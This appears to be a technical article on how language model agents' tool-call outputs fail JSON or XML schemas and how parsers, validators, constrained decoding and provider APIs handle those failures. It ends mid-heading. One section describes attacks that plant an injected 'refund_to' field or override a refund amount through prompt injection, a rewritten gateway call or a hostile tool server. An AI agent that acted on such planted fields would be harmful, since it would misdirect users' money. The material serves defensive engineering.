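# When Language Model Agents Break Their Output Schemas, and What Happens to the Software That Reads Them

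## How an agent's output becomes another program's input

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model only produces text. To cancel a booking, write a file or issue a refund, it writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and an object of arguments in a format that another program can parse and act on. The format is usually JSON, a text notation for structured data, and sometimes XML, an older notation that marks up data with nested tags. Both programs use a shared schema, which specifies in machine-readable form which fields the object may or must have and their types.

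This arrangement can go wrong even when every program in it works as intended. If the model's text breaks the schema, a component along the way can reject it. But an object can also fit the schema and still contain the wrong amount of money, or an extra field that nobody asked for. The consumer (any program that reads the agent's output and acts on it) will usually process such an object anyway.

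### The path of one refund

Take an invented online shop with a support agent. A customer writes that a lamp from order A-1047 arrived broken. The lamp cost $25 and the whole order $250, and the shop's policy is to refund the broken item only. The shop's programmers have declared a tool to the model by giving it a name, a description and a schema for the arguments:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
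  "description": "Refund a customer for an item in an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount":   {"type": "number"},
      "reason":   {"type": "string",
                   "enum": ["damaged", "late", "other"],
                   "default": "other"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The model reads this declaration together with the customer's message and writes the correct arguments:

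```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 25, "reason": "damaged"}
```

Several programs handle that line before $25 leaves the shop's account. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026) describe the steps in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*. The provider's API, or a local inference server if the shop runs its own model, extracts the call from the generated text and turns it into a tool-call object. A gateway may then translate one provider's format into another's, writing the arguments out again. Next, the call reaches the client SDK (the library the shop's code uses to call the provider) and the agent framework (the code that runs the loop of model and tools). They parse the arguments again, find the tool that the call names and often check the arguments against that tool's schema.

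Then a guard allows or blocks the call and logs the decision. A guard can be a policy engine, a filter against data leaks, or a person who clicks "approve". The executor, which runs the tool, then decodes the arguments into its own data structure and often inserts their values into a command, a file path or a database query. The tool's output goes back to the model as new input.

The executor often belongs to someone else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tool servers, and third parties write many of these servers. The guard may therefore be a Python check inside the shop's agent, while the executor is a server that another team maintains in another language.

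Some APIs hand the client a parsed object. Others return the raw text of the arguments, as a JSON document inside a JSON string:

```json
{"type": "function",
 "function": {"name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A-1047\", \"amount\": 25, \"reason\": \"damaged\"}"}}
```

A program can parse this whole response without error and without extracting any details of the refund, because the outer parser treats the arguments as a string. Each later component has to parse the inner document separately, possibly with a different library.

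### JSON, and what it leaves to the parser

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the current internet standard for JSON, defines four primitive types (strings, numbers, booleans and null) and two structured types (arrays and objects). An object is an unordered collection of name/value pairs. Programmers call each pair a field or property, and its name a key.

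The JSON standard requires a program that writes JSON to conform exactly to the grammar. A parser must accept every text that conforms, but it may also accept texts that do not. The same invalid text may therefore parse in one program and fail in another, so a successful parse does not show that a text is valid JSON.

JSON also allows an object to repeat a key. The names within an object "SHOULD be unique", which in internet standards is a recommendation, not a requirement. Bray calls the behaviour of software that receives repeated names unpredictable: many implementations report only the last pair, some report an error, and some return all the pairs. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) records a complaint about the wording, on the grounds that ECMA-404, the other JSON standard, does not require unique names at all. Reviewers rejected the complaint a day later.

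Numbers can also change when a program reads them, because an implementation may limit their range and precision. Software that stores numbers in the common double-precision format can reliably distinguish integers only up to 2^53 − 1 in size. If the shop used numbers as order IDs, such a program would read order 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, which might be another customer's order. A string like "A-1047" avoids the problem.

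### JSON Schema and its XML counterpart

A JSON Schema is itself a JSON document. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) describes a schema as a description of a set of JSON values, and a validator as a process that tests whether an input belongs to that set. An object is schema-valid if the validator accepts it. Tool schemas rely mostly on a handful of keywords.

`type` restricts a value to one of JSON's six types or to "integer", which matches any number with a zero fractional part, such as 25.0. `enum` restricts a value to a fixed list, here the three permitted reasons. `properties` pairs each field name with a schema for that field's value, but it applies only to fields that are present. `required` lists the fields that must be present. The shop's schema accepts a refund with no reason but rejects one whose reason is null, because a field set to null counts as present and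 null is not a string.

Under the rules that Dusseault and colleagues set out, `default` only attaches information that other software may use, for instance to generate documentation or web forms. Keywords must not modify the input during evaluation, so a validator that receives a refund without a reason accepts it and leaves the reason missing, even though a default of "other" is easy to misread as a promise to fill it in. Another component may or may not add the reason later.

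`additionalProperties` governs undeclared fields, the ones the schema does not mention. Setting it to `false` forbids them. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting it to an empty schema, which accepts everything. The *object* page of JSON Schema's own documentation confirms that additional properties are valid by default. The shop's schema leaves it out, so it accepts any object with a string `order_id`, a numeric `amount` and an optional permitted reason, whatever other fields the object contains, even though the schema looks like a complete description of a refund.

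An open schema is useful for holding vendor-specific data or fields that a later version will add, but it is less suitable for a model's output. dottxt's vendor documentation page *additional properties* warns that a model may add a helpful-looking "notes" field that passes validation and causes bugs downstream. Like the shop's schema, every public MCP tool schema that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected is open at its top level.

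JSON Schema is also not yet a finished standard, although it is widely used. According to IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)* (2026), the history page of an Internet Engineering Task Force working group, the group was chartered on 30 April 2026 and aims to request publication as a Proposed Standard by the end of May 2027. The group's August 2026 draft warns implementors not to adopt it yet in place of the widely implemented versions. Several of those versions are in use at the same time. The current revision of MCP defaults to version 2020-12 when a tool schema does not name a version, while many validators also support the older draft-07, which gives some keywords a different meaning.

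The XML counterpart is XSD, the XML Schema Definition language of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In XML the refund would look like this:

```xml
<refund>
  <order_id>A-1047</order_id>
  <amount>25</amount>
  <reason>damaged</reason>
</refund>
```

XML Schema (XSD) has nearly the opposite defaults. According to W3C's *XML Schema Part 0* (2004), an introduction to the language, an element must appear exactly once unless the schema specifies otherwise with `minOccurs` and `maxOccurs`. A type definition also fixes which elements the type contains, and a `sequence` fixes their order. A second `<amount>` or an undeclared `<refund_to>` would therefore violate an ordinary XSD, with no extra keyword needed.

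XSD also treats default values as instructions to the software. If an attribute with a default is missing, the schema processor supplies it. If an element with a default is present but empty, the processor supplies its content, but it does not add a missing element. A program that reads the processor's output can therefore receive data that was not in the document. A JSON Schema validator must never add data this way. XSD 1.1 has been a W3C Recommendation since April 2012 (Gao, Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues, 2012, *W3C XML Schema Definition Language (XSD) 1.1 Part 1*).

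### Parsing, validity and correctness

An agent's output can pass or fail three separate tests of validity, and each test needs different information.

Checking whether text parses requires only the text and a parser, which either returns a value or reports an error. Checking schema validity requires the parsed value and a schema. An object is semantically correct if its values are the ones that the user's request and the facts require, so checking this requires knowing both. To decide whether 25 is the right amount, someone has to know that the lamp cost $25, that it broke, and that the shop refunds single items.

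A schema validator cannot check an order against the shop's database. Dusseault and colleagues require each validation keyword to accept or reject an input using only the schema and the input itself. A database check may well be a good idea, but the shop has to write it as a separate program. Constrained decoding, which during generation blocks every token that would break the schema, has the same limit because it also works from the schema.

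Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, make a similar distinction when they count errors. They group malformed JSON, missing fields, wrong types and values outside an `enum` as "interface misuse". Their "semantic misuse" covers schema-valid calls that do not serve the task, which includes choosing the wrong tool or repeating a useless query as well as supplying wrong values. They place execution failures between the two, where the call fits the schema but something in the environment, such as a missing file, prevents it from succeeding.

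The refund example shows why execution failures need their own name. Suppose the model swaps two digits and writes "A-1074". If no order has that number, the executor returns an error and the model can try again. If one does, the shop refunds the wrong customer. The object contains the same mistake in both cases, and whether it causes an error depends only on which orders are in the database.

Sigdel and Baral also ran a pilot in which a model received the same information about its tools either as prose or as JSON Schemas, with and without detailed error messages. The schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse. The model was tiny by current standards, at half a billion parameters, and completed no task under any condition, so the pilot is poor evidence about how often agents err. It does show that one kind of error can fall without the other, as one would expect if a schema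 carries information about form and little about the task.

### Six ways to break the call

The plainest breach is text that does not parse. The model hits its output limit, or wraps the object in a friendly sentence, and the consumer gets something like this:

```
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 2
```

A strict parser reports an error, and the framework can pass the error to the model and ask for another attempt. A lenient parser may instead add the missing brace. Here that would be worse than an error, because the model was partway through writing 25, and the repaired object would match the schema but refund $2 instead of $25.

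Next, a required field may be missing, or a field may have the wrong type:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "reason": "damaged"}
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": "25", "reason": "damaged"}
```

Both lines parse, but neither is schema-valid. The line with "25" in quotation marks contains the right figure, so an output can fail one test and still pass a later one. A consumer detects these breaches only if it validates its input. Otherwise, the outcome depends on its code. One program converts "25" to a number without a warning, another crashes when it first tries to do arithmetic with it, and a carelessly written one treats the missing amount as zero and reports that the refund went through. This last outcome is a silent failure, in which a consumer mishandles a request but reports success.

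An undeclared field is harder to catch:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 25, "reason": "damaged", "refund_to": "card-8812"}
```

This object is valid under the shop's schema, but it would be invalid if the schema set `additionalProperties` to `false`. If the executor copies only the three known fields, it drops `refund_to` and the customer gets the money. If the executor forwards every field, the payment service may send the money to card-8812, provided it recognizes a field named `refund_to`.

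A field may also appear twice:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 25, "amount": 250, "reason": "damaged"}
```

The JSON grammar permits an object to repeat a key. JavaScript's parser keeps the last value, while other parsers keep the first or reject the document. Validators commonly check the parsed result, so they can't detect the repetition once the parser has discarded one of the values. Dusseault and colleagues leave the behaviour undefined, reasoning that an object cannot have two properties with the same key.

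Then there is the valid object with a wrong value:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 250, "reason": "damaged"}
```

The model has refunded the whole order. Every parser reads this object the same way, every validator accepts it, and 250 is an ordinary refund amount, so nothing in the text distinguishes it from a correct call.

The remaining case involves no mistake by the model. Imagine a different customer who has agreed a $25 refund with the shop but given no reason, so that the model properly omits the optional field:

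```json
{"order_id": "A-2210", "amount": 25}
```

The shop requires a manager's approval for refunds with the reason "other". The guard checks the call for that reason, finds no reason given, and lets the call through. The executor then fills in the schema's default reason, "other", and pays the refund without approval. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz point out that only some components fill in defaults. Two programs are in parser disagreement when they read the same bytes as different objects. A repeated key can cause this, but as this refund shows, even a well-formed object can be read in two ways.

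| Arguments | Parses | Schema-valid | Semantically correct | What the consumer can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text cut off after `"amount": 2` | No, with a strict parser | Not applicable | Not applicable | A parse error, unless a lenient parser repairs the text |
| `amount` missing | Yes | No | No | A validation error, if it validates |
| `amount` is `"25"` | Yes | No | Right figure, wrong type | A validation error, if it validates |
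| Extra field `refund_to` | Yes | Yes, unless the schema forbids extras | No | Nothing, with an open schema |
| `amount` given twice | With most parsers | Undefined | Depends on the copy the parser keeps | An error from some parsers, otherwise nothing |
| `amount` is 250 | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing, without a check against the order |
| `reason` omitted, default unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless someone compares the two readings |

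An unusable object therefore often does less harm than a valid one with a wrong value. A parse error stops the refund and makes the agent try again, which can matter if the agent has a strict step limit. But a refund of $250 instead of $25 goes through, is logged as a success, and is discovered when somebody reconciles the accounts.

### When an outsider chooses the field

A model can invent `refund_to` or get the amount wrong on its own, but an attacker can also cause either error. In field injection, an outsider causes the output to include a field that the application's designer did not intend, such as `"refund_to": "card-8812"` in the refund's arguments. In field override, an outsider causes an intended field to take a value of the outsider's choosing, such as a refund amount of 250 instead of 25.

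Both definitions depend on who caused the change, not on how. The attacker might use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads so that the model acts against the user's wishes. An attacker who controls a gateway might instead rewrite the call in transit, perhaps by adding a second `amount` that only the executor will use. An attacker who runs the tool server and writes the schema can declare `refund_to` there, and the model will fill it in as it would any other field. An injected field can therefore be declared in the schema, and an undeclared field can come from the model without any attacker, as the stray "notes" field did.

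The available checks also differ. Closing the schema with `additionalProperties: false` blocks an injected `refund_to` if the schema in use is the designer's own and both the guard and the executor enforce it. It doesn't stop an override of `amount`, because the schema allows that field. The designer can limit the overriding value with other keywords. A `maximum` of 100 on `amount` would stop a fraudulent refund of $250, but not one of $99.

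## Why models break a schema, and what constrained decoding guarantees

A model can break the refund schema even without an attacker, because nothing in how it generates text enforces a format. It writes one token (a word, part of a word or punctuation) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program running the model picks one token according to those probabilities.

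Softmax gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero, so training makes tokens that would break the JSON unlikely but not impossible. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't prevent errors, because that token is sometimes wrong. *Think Inside the JSON* (Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the share of correct JSON ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the task and the model.

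Longer outputs are more likely to contain a format error. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a format-breaking token at each step, independently of the other steps. A refund call of 50 tokens then has no format errors 99.5% of the time, but a report of 5,000 tokens has none only 61% of the time. Real errors cluster at the difficult places in a text, so they are not independent.

Nesting creates such places. A model has to close brackets in the reverse of the order in which it opened them, sometimes hundreds of tokens later. Quotation marks inside strings create others. If the shop's refund had a field for notes, and the model copied a customer's words into it without escaping the quotation marks, the result would be:

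```
{"note": "The box said "fragile" on it"}
```

A JSON string ends at the next quotation mark without a backslash before it, so a parser reads `"The box said "` as the whole note and fails at the f that follows. Rare schemas cause a different error. The field name `amount` appears in many payment objects in a model's training data, so if the shop calls the field `amt_gross_2`, the model may still assign some probability to `amount`.

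*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026), a report on an agent system that ran for 23 days, lists missing commas, unescaped quotes, truncated output and invented field names as frequent faults in JSON from language models. The list comes from building one system and includes no error rates, but the faults are what we would expect from the mechanism.

### From a schema to a mask

Constrained decoding changes how the program picks each token and leaves the model unchanged. Before generation begins, software compiles the schema into a formal description of every text that satisfies it. A finite automaton, which is a set of states with permitted moves between them, is enough for a flat object like the refund. Objects that can nest without limit need a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves.

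Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained in a 2024 comment, republished by the programmer Simon Willison, that the first request with a new schema is slow because OpenAI has to compile the schema into a context-free grammar. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company also compiles schemas into grammars and keeps each one for 24 hours after its last use.

The decoding engine tracks where the text so far stands in the grammar and works out which tokens may come next. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule. An ordinary token may come next if adding it to the text so far can still lead to a complete valid text. The stop token, which ends the output, may come next only if the text so far is already complete.

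In the refund example, only a space or a token that can begin a number may follow `"amount": `. A quotation mark is not allowed there, so the model cannot write `"25"` instead of `25`. After `"reason": "`, the model may write `damaged`, or just `dam` if that is a token in its vocabulary, but not `broken`. It also cannot stop before writing the closing brace.

The engine then masks the other tokens and renormalises, meaning that it scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1:

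```
p'(t) = p(t) m(t) / Σ_u p(u) m(u)
```

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token t, m(t) is 1 if t may come next and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Engines usually implement this by adding minus infinity to the blocked tokens' scores before softmax. The program picks a token from p', the engine updates its position in the grammar, and the cycle repeats.

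*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that if this process ends with the stop token, the output belongs to the language the grammar describes. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which names XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines as engines of this kind, adds that the guarantee requires an exact engine and covers neither termination nor semantic correctness. Engines differ in how much of JSON Schema they support, which the benchmark JSONSchemaBench measures.

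Constrained decoding does not guarantee that the model will stop. The shop's `order_id` may be any string, so a malfunctioning model can keep adding characters to it indefinitely without breaking the schema. Sanders described failures under constrained decoding as "rarer but more catastrophic" because the model can print valid text in a loop until it hits the output limit, and the customer pays for all of it.

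A mask can also turn a visible error into an invisible one. Take the note about the fragile box again. Once the model has written the unescaped quotation mark before "fragile", the grammar treats the string as finished, and the engine blocks the letter f. If the note is the only field, the model can do little except close the object:

```json
{"note": "The box said "}
```

Because the mask keeps the object valid, the consumer gets half a note, and the parser never reports the error that would have let the agent try again.

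### A valid answer without the doubt

Suppose the shop asks a model to decide refund requests by filling in one field, `decision`, whose `enum` allows only "approve" and "deny". For one difficult request, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "unsure", 0.2 to "approve" and 0.1 to "deny", where each word is a single token. The mask removes "unsure". Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.3, raises "approve" to 0.67 and "deny" to 0.33.

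A program that always takes the most probable token will now approve the refund. It outputs `{"decision": "approve"}`, just as it would if the model had given approval nearly all of the probability. The consumer cannot tell that the model gave approval only a fifth of the probability unless it also requests the probabilities from before masking.

The shop can repair this in the schema:

```json
"decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "deny", "unsure"]}
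```

The mask now allows all three words, the probabilities stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the most probable answer is "unsure". The shop still has to write code that sends the "unsure" cases to a person. A field that holds a number or free text can permit `null` for the same purpose.

OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes the same danger more generally. Because a model will always try to follow the schema, it can invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. OpenAI recommends telling the model in the prompt what to return in that case, such as empty parameters or a set sentence. The schema must also allow that response, because an instruction to answer "unsure" has no effect if the mask blocks the word.

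Masking has a further effect when an answer spans several tokens. Suppose a schema permits only "approve_full" and "deny". The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to starting with "approve" and 0.4 to "deny". After "approve", it assigns 0.9 to "_partial", which the schema's author forgot to include, and 0.1 to "_full". Without masking, the model would write "approve_partial" 54% of the time, "deny" 40% and "approve_full" 6%.

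If the shop could keep only the valid answers in their original proportions, it would get "deny" in 0.40 / 0.46 = 87% of cases. Masking, however, changes nothing at the first step, because both first tokens are valid, so the model still starts with "approve" 60% of the time. At the second step, masking removes "_partial", and the model has to write "_full". The shop therefore pays full refunds in 60% of cases, although a full refund was the model's least likely answer.

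*Attention Meets Reachability* proves with a small example that masked decoding can produce a different distribution over valid texts from the model's own. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows the same distortion with 17 valid strings to which a model assigns equal probability. Each should appear with probability 1/17, but masking changes these probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) attributes the distortion to the mask, which records whether a valid ending exists but not how probable one is under the model. Computing that probability exactly would require summing the probabilities of all valid endings at every step, which is generally impractical.

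*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how much each step distorts the model's distribution, using the share of probability, α, that the permitted tokens held before masking. The distortion at each step is log(1/α), and these amounts add up over the output. In the "unsure" example, α is 0.3, so the distortion is 1.2 in natural logarithms. A step adds almost no distortion when the model would have written a valid token anyway. In the paper's toy example, α stays below 0.53 throughout and is close to zero for the first tokens.

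This matters mostly for models that put low probability on valid tokens. A strong model that has just read the schema usually puts nearly all its probability on them, so the mask changes little. But the failure in the refund example occurs when the `enum` lacks the right option, and a better model does not fix the schema.

### When the providers' guarantees lapse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer constrained output through their APIs. OpenAI promises that responses will always adhere to the supplied schema. Anthropic uses the word "guarantee", as does Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025). The detailed documentation lists exceptions.

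Token limits are the simplest exception. If a response reaches its maximum length, generation stops even if the output is incomplete, and no mask can prevent that. Anthropic marks such a response with the stop reason `max_tokens`. OpenAI marks it with the finish reason `length` in its older Chat Completions API and with the status `incomplete` in the newer Responses API. A consumer should check for these before parsing anything, especially since parsers handle truncated text differently. OpenAI lists two more causes of partial output in its guidance on JSON mode, an older option that ensures valid JSON but not any particular schema. A content filter can halt generation, or the model can produce a stop token that the developer has set.

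If a decoder strictly enforced the refund schema, the model would have no way to decline a request, so the providers let a refusal override the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic returns it with the stop reason `refusal` and HTTP status 200, the code for success, so software that checks only the status code may try to parse the refusal as a refund. Anthropic also warns that a schema field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal.

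Anthropic documents that its structured outputs do not guarantee the capitalisation of `enum` values, so a model may return "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". The response completes normally, with no signal that the value differs from the schema. If the shop had a reason called "Damaged in transit" and a guard that looked for exactly that string, the model could return "Damaged In Transit" and the guard would miss it. Anthropic advises developers to compare such values case-insensitively. The exception also applies to tool calls, so Anthropic's *Strict tool use* overstates the guarantee when it assures developers that they need not validate and retry those calls.

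The guarantee also extends only to the keywords that a provider supports. Google's *Structured outputs* and its counterparts at the other two companies each describe a subset of JSON Schema, and the subsets differ:

| In the schema | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional fields | Not allowed; a required field may permit `null` instead | Allowed, up to 24 per request | Allowed |
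| `additionalProperties` | Must be `false` | Must be `false` | `true`, `false` or a schema |
| `maximum` on a number | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Not supported | Supported |
| `minItems` and `maxItems` on a list | Supported, except for fine-tuned models | Only a `minItems` of 0 or 1 | Supported |

OpenAI and Anthropic would not accept the shop's refund schema in strict mode until it forbade undeclared fields, which would also prevent the model from adding a stray `refund_to`. OpenAI would also require the shop to make `reason` mandatory. If the shop allows `null` there, the model can write `"reason": null` when a customer gives no reason, and an executor that fills in defaults only for missing fields will leave the `null` in place.

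A constraint such as a `maximum` on `amount` can get lost. Anthropic's API returns an error if a schema contains `maximum`. Most of Anthropic's SDK helpers avoid the error by removing the keyword and writing the limit into the field's description, where the model can read it but the decoder does not enforce it. Some helpers then check the response against the original schema. With the others, neither the decoder nor the helper enforces the limit.

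Maps have a similar problem. If a developer declares a map field without listing its keys, Anthropic's Python and TypeScript SDKs send it as an object with no properties, so the model can return only `{}`. The Java and Ruby SDKs raise an error instead, which is surely better.

Very complex schemas may not compile. Anthropic stops compiling after 180 seconds and says that each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. Google may also reject large or deeply nested schemas, and the ScrapeGraphAI-100k dataset includes such rejections by providers. Anthropic recommends making parameters required where possible, which makes the schema easier to compile but forces the model to supply a value. Permitting `null` would let the model indicate that it doesn't know the value, but Anthropic allows only 16 fields with more than one type per request because they require especially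 heavy computation to compile. Developers with a large schema may therefore have to choose which fields can be `null`.

### Tool calls outside strict mode

Many tool calls have no schema guarantee because nobody turned on strict mode. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, calls outside strict mode follow the schema on a best-effort basis. Chat Completions leaves strict mode off by default. If a developer does not set it in the Responses API, OpenAI tries to convert the schema into a form that strict mode accepts. If that fails, it falls back to best effort and shows `strict: false` in the response. A programmer could therefore add one unsupported keyword to a working schema and lose the guarantee without getting an error. OpenAI's fine-tuned models also lose strict mode in any turn where they call several functions.

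Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes three modes in which Gemini can call functions. ANY forces the model to make a call, while VALIDATED lets it choose between a call and ordinary text. Google promises schema adherence for both, but not for AUTO, the default when an application only declares functions. Google also says, more cautiously, that VALIDATED reduces malformed calls compared with AUTO.

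In Anthropic's API, developers set `strict: true` separately on each tool, for at most 20 tools per request. The company's computer-use and browser toolsets do not accept the setting. Anthropic warns that without it, the model may write the string "two" or "2" where the schema requires an integer.

The provider's guarantee covers even a strict call only as it leaves the decoder, so it does not cover arguments that a gateway later rewrites. The program that reads the call may also expect a different schema from the one the developer sent. OpenAI recommends generating the schema from the program's type definitions, or the definitions from the schema, because hand-written copies drift apart. Google advises developers to always validate values, which is good advice for customers of all three providers.

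### Training for adherence

Developers can also train a model to make wrong tokens less likely instead of blocking them. Agarwal and colleagues at the software company MasterControl wanted to turn old production records from drug manufacturing into JSON that fits a set schema. They took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained it first with reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs of unstructured text and finished JSON, then with supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with written-out reasoning.

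On about 6,500 test rows, the trained model filled in 62.41% of fields correctly on average, compared with 42.88% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43% for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The trained model also produced less stray or malformed text, 0.27% compared with about 11% for each of the other two.

The result shows that a small model can learn a narrow format with little compute, although it still got more than a third of the fields wrong. The first stage of training took 20 hours on eight graphics processors, and the second took about three hours on one. The comparison is weak evidence about today's large models because it dates from February 2025 and sets a specialized model against general-purpose ones.

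The first-stage reward helps explain the limits of such training, because it can give a badly wrong answer a high score. It averages the fraction of top-level fields that match the correct answer with the ratio between the lengths of the two objects. If the correct refund is $25 and the model writes $250 but gets the other two fields right, the lengths are almost equal and the reward is about 0.8 out of 1, even though the refund is ten times too large.

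Training and constrained decoding can also be combined. *GrammarRL* keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewards the model for the whole finished output. Because the reward is based on what the model produces under the mask, training should be able to shift probability away from openings that lead to bad endings, such as "approve" in the refund example. A frozen copy of the original model serves as a reference to keep the trained model from moving too far from it.

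### Retry, and the case for XML

A consumer can also let the model write freely, validate the result and ask again if it fails. If the consumer discards invalid outputs and repeats the same prompt, the outputs it accepts follow the model's own distribution over valid answers, which is a statistical advantage over masking. In the partial-refund example, it would accept "deny" 87% of the time, after 2.2 attempts on average. The shop could also log rejected attempts, and if many were "approve_partial", it would soon see that its schema lacked that option.

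Retrying adds delay and cost, and it may never produce a valid answer, especially if the same prompt keeps producing the same mistake. Many programs therefore add the validator's error message to the next prompt. The statistical property no longer holds exactly once the prompt changes, but the model gets a chance to correct itself.

Brady's Springdrift works this way, with XML instead of JSON. Its XStructor component asks a model for XML, cleans up the response, validates it against an XSD schema and, if validation fails, retries with the error message, up to a set number of times. Five parts of the system use it, including the safety checks and the agent's memory. Brady argues that programs which read JSON from language models tend to collect special-case repair rules that silently accept changes in the format, while an XSD validator either accepts a document or rejects it.

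That is a good argument against repair but a weaker one for XML, because a JSON Schema validator also either accepts or rejects the output, and a program can retry just as easily on the errors it reports. XSD does have the advantage of being stricter by default about undeclared elements.

XML also avoids some escaping errors and introduces others. The quotation marks in `<note>The box said "fragile" on it</note>` need no escaping, although they would inside a JSON string. The customer name "Smith & Sons" is fine in JSON but breaks an XML document unless the model writes the ampersand as `&amp;`. Brady presents Springdrift as a case study of one installation with one operator, so it cannot show which format models get right more often.

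Providers offer ready-made guarantees for JSON Schema, so developers who choose XML usually give them up. OpenAI's custom tools are a partial exception because they accept a grammar written by the developer, which could describe simple XML. OpenAI advises keeping these grammars simple. A complicated one can lead the model to produce long or repetitive output that is syntactically valid but semantically wrong.

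### What repair hides

Automatic repair fixes the output without calling the model again. A library removes a stray sentence around an object, adds missing brackets, converts "25" to 25, or maps an unfamiliar field name to the expected one. This is quick and takes little compute, and it is often the sensible choice for harmless faults like the stray sentence. But when the output doesn't show what the correct fix is, repair can produce a wrong value, as in the truncated refund, where an added brace turned an unfinished 25 into a valid 2.

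Repair can also hide drift, as Brady warns. Suppose the shop's provider updates its model, and the new version sometimes writes `refund_amount` instead of `amount`. A repair rule maps one name to the other, and every refund goes through. The shop's dashboard shows no errors, so nobody notices when the share of calls that need the rule rises from 1% to 30%. Then the model starts to write `refund_amount_cents`. The rule is loosely written and matches that too, and a customer who was owed $25 receives $2,500. A validator in front of the repair step would have recorded the first `refund_amount` as an error, while the refunds were still correct.

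## Benchmarks: valid form and correct values

On a small schema like the shop's refund, a recent model with a constrained decoder writes a valid object almost every time. The values in the object are wrong much more often than the object is invalid. Researchers have measured both error rates on ordinary inputs, with no attacker, and found a gap in nearly every test. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the task and how strictly the answers are scored.

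### Which schemas an engine can enforce

In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), Geng, Cooper and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from public code repositories, function-calling data, server configuration files and other real sources. They tested six constrained decoding engines on most of them: the open-source Guidance, Llama.cpp, Outlines and XGrammar, and the closed engines behind the OpenAI and Google Gemini APIs.

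The study reported three figures for each engine. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that the engine accepts without an error or a crash. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output in the experiment also satisfied the schema. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, so it estimates how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema.

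The easiest and hardest of the GitHub and function-call collections in the experiment differ enormously:

| Engine | Function calls: declared | Empirical | Compliance | Hard GitHub schemas: declared | Empirical | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 41% | 69% |
| Llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 97% | 61% | 39% | 63% |
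| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 96% | 47% | 3% | 6% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 93% | 69% | 28% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 100% | 9% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | 100% | Under 1% | – | – |

The shop's refund schema belongs with the function-call schemas. A model with one billion parameters and no constraint wrote valid objects for 90% of those, and the open-source engines raised that figure by three to six percentage points. The hard schemas have between 100 and 500 fields each. The same model wrote valid objects for 13% of them without constraint, and the best engine reached 41%. The open-source engines all used this model, while OpenAI and Google used their own, so the empirical coverage of the two groups is not directly comparable.

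OpenAI's engine rejected 91% of the hard schemas but produced valid output for every one it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more but produced valid output for fewer than half of those. OpenAI's approach is less convenient but safer, because a developer whose schema is rejected learns of the problem before any customer does. Some of the failures were timeouts. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate the object, and Outlines often ran out of time.

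A valid output doesn't prove that an engine would have blocked an invalid one, since the model may have written valid text anyway. So Geng and colleagues also used the official JSON Schema Test Suite, which lists valid and invalid values for schemas in 45 categories, roughly one for each feature of the language. XGrammar let at least one invalid value through in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar.

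Those figures date from January 2025, but some of the gaps remain. *DConstrain* (2026), which presents a newer engine, tested XGrammar on 305 schemas that its own compiler had rejected over the keywords `oneOf` and `allOf`. XGrammar 0.2.8 compiled 298 of them, and the older version 0.1.27 accepted schema-violating text for 123. The keyword `oneOf` requires a value to match exactly one schema in a list. If the list contains "integer" and "number", the value 0 matches both and is invalid, yet both XGrammar versions accept it. The test used deliberately difficult schemas, so it does not give an overall error rate. Unsupported schema features alone stopped the new engine from compiling 13.7% of the benchmark.

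Generation can also fail after a schema compiles. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) raised the output limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens for several existing grammar-based methods, but their schema validity stayed well below 100%. The grammar allowed the decoders to keep opening nested objects and lists, and nothing steered them towards finishing, so the larger limit mostly produced more brackets.

### Valid objects with wrong values

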